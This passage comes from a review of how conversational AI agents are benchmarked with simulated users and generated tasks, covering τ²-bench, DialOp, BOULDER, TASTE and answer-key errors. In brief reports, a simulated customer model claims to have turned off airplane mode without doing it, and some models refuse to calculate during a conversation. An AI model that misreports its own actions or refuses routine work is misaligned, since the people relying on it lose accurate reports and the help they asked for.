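|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no customer tools | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail, no customer tools | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom, customer has a phone | 50 | 16% | 6% |

There were 20 conversations with an error in retail and 8 in telecom, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Only 6 and 3 of these had a serious error, so that difference could easily be chance. Phone repairs also differ from shopping in other ways. Giving the retail customer tools would have been a more direct test, but Barres and colleagues didn't try it.

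Jain and Sandhu's results suggest the opposite. Averaged over their seven simulators, the simulated customer obeyed every rule in 82% of retail conversations but only 55% of telecom ones. They used different simulators and stricter checks, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, giving the simulated customer a phone with a fixed state doesn't prevent it from talking too much.

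A simulator can also fail to use its tools. In one telecom conversation, Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never did. The final score doesn't rely on such statements because the program checks the phone itself, but the agent still has to work with a false report.

Barres and colleagues also removed the simulated customer and let the agent operate the phone itself. The success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. This difference shows how much harder the task is with a partner, although some of the difference may come from the simulated customer's errors.

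DialOp could use its environment in a similar way. The tourist already sees a score for every proposal, so a program could decide when to accept and leave only the wording to a language model. The simulated principals and parents in Drossman and colleagues' work have a hidden formula for the value of each timetable, so a program could make their decisions too. In either case, the program would not control how much the simulated person reveals.

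### Why new problems don't fix an old partner

If a simulated tourist in Planning always lists all ten preferences in the first message, a travel agent that never asks a question could do as well as one that asks good questions. Drawing more instances wouldn't help, because each new seed changes the preferences but the simulator still lists them all at the start.

More conversations reduce only the errors that vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds 64% of the time with people and 78% with a simulator. After 100 conversations with the simulator, the estimated success rate will be about 78%, with a standard error of 4 points. With 10,000 conversations on new problems, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still about 14 points above the agent's success rate with people.

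This may not matter for ranking models, because the order stays the same if the simulator makes the task easier by the same amount for every agent. But a talkative tourist mostly helps agents that don't ask questions, and could move them up the ranking. The studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues each used only one agent in their human conversations, so they can't show how often this happens. *SimulatorArena* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence. According to Hathidara and colleagues, it found that simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing.

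A tester can vary the partner as well as the problem. τ²-bench randomly gives some telecom customers a personality, either a patient 41-year-old office administrator or a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Customers with no stated personality were about as difficult as the librarian, or more so. But one language model plays all of these customers, so they may share habits that the descriptions don't change. Using several models as customers would help less if nearly all of them were more cooperative than people, because the average score would still be too high.

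Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. For DialOp, 50 conversations with each of five models would take about 35 hours of people's time, assuming one person per conversation and the human pairs' average length of just over eight minutes. Mediation would need two people per conversation to play the two friends.

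## Do generated problems measure skills that matter outside the test?

A model could earn high rewards in DialOp's Planning task on new instances, with real people as tourists, and still be a poor travel agent. The reward measures how well the model helps people choose three invented places to suit preferences that a program generated for them. Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports claims about the skill a test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

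Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish several kinds of validity. Applied to Planning, five of them raise these questions:

| Kind of validity | Question about Planning |
|---|---|
| Content | Does choosing three places cover the important parts of planning a trip? |
| Ecological | Does a tourist with a list of preferences behave like a real customer? |
| Predictive | Do models with higher rewards go on to plan better trips for real customers? |
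| Convergent | Does the reward agree with other tests of the same skill? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from tests of other skills, such as arithmetic? |

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They also warn about unrepresentative problems. AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score there doesn't predict success with awkward numbers. Randomly generated problems can also be unrepresentative, because they contain combinations that rarely occur in real life.

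### What a generator leaves out

In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration*, the decision problem stays fixed for the whole conversation. A real tourist might realise they want to spend the day outdoors only after hearing about a boat trip. In the Planning task, the tourist can learn how much an itinerary is worth, but nothing the agent says can change its value. An agent that is good at suggesting things customers hadn't considered gets credit for this only if the generator has already given the tourist a preference for them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their players had to be told their preferences, which real users would already know.

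The scoring formula also limits the preferences a tourist can have. If a bar with live music is worth 4 points, three such bars are worth 12, although many people would enjoy the third less than the first. Lin and colleagues note that the reward could be any function of the decision, so a generator could subtract points for repetition. But they also want to keep people involved in decisions, partly because people know about "fuzzy real-world constraints" that a computer can't easily represent. A program can't score a constraint that nobody can formalise, so the environment leaves out some of the knowledge that makes the human partner useful.

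Drawing values independently also removes the links between facts. In Assignment, a remark about a reviewer's expertise is useless because the program draws every score separately. If each reviewer had a number for their expertise in each of two topics, and each paper had a number for how much it covered each topic, those 32 numbers would determine all 64 scores, and one such remark could help with a whole row of the table. Lin and colleagues suggest making the task more realistic by giving the organisers slightly wrong scores and letting what they know depend on who they are.

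Randomising the features of Caribbean Corner stops a model from using memorised facts about the restaurant, but it also makes common sense less useful. A real travel agent would expect a scruffy bar to be cheap. But the more closely a generator follows such patterns, the more a model can guess from its training without asking.

Generated preferences also use stock phrases, while recorded conversations preserve the wording of real people. A live partner can vary the wording, but simulated customers have their own recurring patterns.

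### The same problem, alone and in a conversation

Adding a conversation to a problem can change what the score measures. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested this with BOULDER, a set of eight travel tasks that include adding up ticket prices, finding the last train before sunset, comparing restaurants' opening hours and choosing the shortest walk between sights. A program creates each problem from an adapted version of the MultiWOZ database and calculates the answer, so testers can generate new problems at any time.

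Each problem comes in two forms. In one, the model gets a question and the data it needs. In the other, the same data appear as search results in a conversation between a customer and a travel assistant, and the model has to answer the customer's last message. The earlier messages come from templates, which a language model paraphrased for variety. The researchers checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

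Eight models each tried 100 problems per task. When the problems were presented on their own, seven models averaged between about 0.87 and 0.97. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged just over 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores fell substantially when the problems were presented in conversation. The drop was generally larger for small models, but it was statistically significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

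In one example, the sun set at 19:57. A model that saw the problem alone correctly chose a train leaving at 17:59, but the answer given in the conversation was a train leaving at 19:59, after sunset.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Spread the standalone problem over several messages | Fell |
| Merge the conversation into one message | Rose |
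| Remove the search tools from the conversation | Often rose, but stayed below the standalone scores |
| Remove only the topics and tools that the task didn't need | Rose for some models and fell for others |
| Add the assistant's role instructions to the standalone problem | Fell for about half the models |
| Tell the assistant to take more time if it needs to reason | Rose for some models, but a large gap remained |

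The clearest drop in performance came from spreading the problem over several messages. Laban and colleagues also found that models did worse over several turns, which they attributed partly to models sticking with their own early answers. That can't explain the drop here, because all the assistant's earlier messages came from templates.

Response style may be part of the explanation. The models usually worked through a standalone problem step by step, but in conversation they wrote shorter replies, even without an instruction to be brief, and often gave an answer before justifying it. Some refused to calculate, and others guessed a direction from street names even though they had the coordinates. Models that reason privately before replying might avoid these mistakes, but Kartáč and colleagues considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant.

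The lower score is probably a better measure than the standalone score of how often a travel assistant quotes the right price, but it is misleading as a measure of arithmetic because the same model can do the sum in another setting. DialOp scores are ambiguous in the same way, since a poor itinerary may come from weak reasoning or from a habit of answering too quickly. Testing the same decision problem with and without the conversation would help to separate these causes.

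BOULDER still covers only part of a conversation. The model writes a single reply, so it has no chance to correct itself if the customer points out that the sun has already set.

### What the scores agree with

Another way to investigate a test's validity is to compare its ranking of models with other rankings. In May 2024, Beyer and colleagues did this for *clembench*. Its ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.65 with the ranking by people's votes on Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, but only 0.39 with that of HELM, a collection of mostly fixed tests with reference answers. These correlations mean that *clembench* ranked roughly 76 of 435 pairs of models in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena, and roughly 47 of 153 in the opposite order from HELM.

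Beyer and colleagues point out that the games come closer to the ranking based on human interaction, without human participants. But the first comparison covered 30 models and the second only 18, and a different mix of strong and weak models can change a correlation even if the tests stay the same. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

Even a high correlation is weak evidence that two tests measure the same skill. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they tend to be older and have had more practice. Similarly, newer or larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. If two tests each had a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.60, not far below the 0.65 between *clembench*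 and Chatbot Arena.

A correlation can also disappear once developers start training for the test. Horst and colleagues doubled a small model's game score with imitation training, but the same training lowered its exam scores. Even if game and exam scores rise together across models that haven't practised the games, a high game score is weak evidence of a high exam score for a model that has.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) looked for more specific links. It tested eight open-weight models on two exam-style benchmarks, seven *clembench* games, and separate tests of abilities such as planning and working memory. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, did almost equally well on the exam-style benchmarks but very differently in several of the games. The games therefore measure something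 besides size, which could be conversational skill or familiarity with the required format.

Logical and causal reasoning correlated with performance on both the games and the exams. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games, as one might expect if conversation depends on them. Momentè and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and the small number of models is a good reason for caution. With eight models, Kendall's tau has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, so an ability's correlation could be slightly above that threshold for games and slightly below it for exams. They also tested 11 abilities against both kinds of test, and about one of those 22 correlations would be significant by chance.

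They recommend combining all three methods. If a model improves at Taboo, for instance, a separate test of working memory could help show why. However, many available tests were designed for people, and a model may pass them in a different way.

### Letting language models write the tasks

A fixed formula can keep changing the numbers in a problem, but it produces only a few kinds of situation. Language models can write more varied situations. *A Matter of TASTE* uses language models to extend τ²-bench, whose original tasks had become too easy for the best models.

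People who write tasks for agents usually invent a customer's story first and then work out which actions solve it. This tends to repeat the same combinations of actions. TASTE starts with the actions and fits the story to them. To avoid near-duplicates, it groups similar action sequences and uses one from each group. The proportion of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%.

Another step makes the tasks harder. A language model rewrites the customer to be vaguer or less cooperative and adds decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. These are some of the success rates on a corrected version of τ²-bench and on the new tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer:

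| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82% → 56% | 87% → 55% | 94% → 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% → 34% | 69% → 61% | 62% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 48% → 36% | 67% → 54% | 80% → 61% |
| Qwen-32B | 36% → 10% | 56% → 39% | 28% → 31% |

The new tasks leave the models more room to improve, but they don't always separate the models better. In telecom, the gap between the best and worst of these models shrank from 66 points to 30, and Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-3.1 scored the same.

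The deliberate obstacles probably explain most of the drop. In a comparison using two agents, success rates were 36–55% lower on the hardened tasks than on the plain versions when Gemini 3 did the hardening, and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did it. The scores therefore depend partly on which model designed the obstacles, and the TASTE team chose Gemini 3. Real customers can be vague and difficult, but without a comparison with them, it is hard to know whether the customers in the hardened tasks are more realistic or just harder to serve.

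Tasks written this way also lack an advantage of DialOp, whose program can calculate the best decision directly from the numbers. When a language model writes a story to fit a list of actions, the story may omit a necessary fact or allow a different solution. TASTE therefore has an agent try each task with incomplete hints about the solution and rejects the task if the agent fails.

To test this check, the team ran it on τ²-bench tasks that an earlier audit had labelled sound or faulty. Of the tasks that passed, 100% in airline and 97% in retail were sound. These figures look excellent, but most of the tasks were sound to begin with. The retail sample had only nine faulty tasks, and the published percentages imply that about two of them passed, along with 83% of the sound ones. If half of a new batch were faulty, the same pass rates would give:

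share of accepted tasks that are sound = 0.83 / (0.83 + 2/9) ≈ 0.79

Nine tasks are too few to measure the second rate well. More reassuringly, the team examined all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found none of them faulty. Unsolved tasks were a sensible place to look because a wrong answer key would usually leave a task unsolved.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method outside dialogue. Its system, FLAME, writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. One model works out a solution in steps and then writes a question to match, and another model checks the result. The questions are spread almost evenly across the textbooks' chapters, partly because the system writes them chapter by chapter.

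Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions. Islam and colleagues compare these results with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The finance result is encouraging, but 3 errors in 100 could easily come from a true rate of 5% or more.

Generating all 1,854 questions cost $515. The experts took an average of 24 minutes to check a question, so checking the whole set would take about 740 hours. Islam and colleagues say that their method doesn't eliminate errors and that experts still need to validate the questions.

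BOULDER calculates the answers with a program and uses a language model only to change the wording of the conversation. This limits how much the stories can vary, but it leaves much less for people to check.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors can also remain for years in widely used tasks. On 18 March 2026, Barres announced τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, with more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks. Barres and colleagues describe the faults as incorrect expected actions, ambiguous instructions, impossible constraints and missing fallback behaviour.

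The fixes draw on *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which Amazon researchers reviewed every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench. In one retail task, the answer key included exchanging an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy required a different option. In an airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight without the change or cancellation that the policy required. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both. Other tasks were ambiguous. In one, the customer's instructions were to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file, and the grader accepted only one.

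Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail. They corrected the answers, added detail to the instructions and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
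| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the corrected airline tasks. The original scores were close enough that their order could have been chance, but the new scores revealed a 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking. Some of the improvement may be because the extra detail in the instructions also made the tasks easier.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. The best score was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that Princeton kept. The faults may not account for the whole difference, because the remaining tasks may also be easier.

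Drawing new instances doesn't protect against this kind of error, because a mistake in a generator's scoring formula can recur in every instance. Having people play helps reveal serious faults. DialOp's human pairs came close to the maximum reward, and Beyer and colleagues averaged 86.93 when they played four *clembench* games themselves, compared with an overall score of 58.30 for the best model. They knew the games well, so ordinary players might have done worse, but their scores show the problems were solvable.
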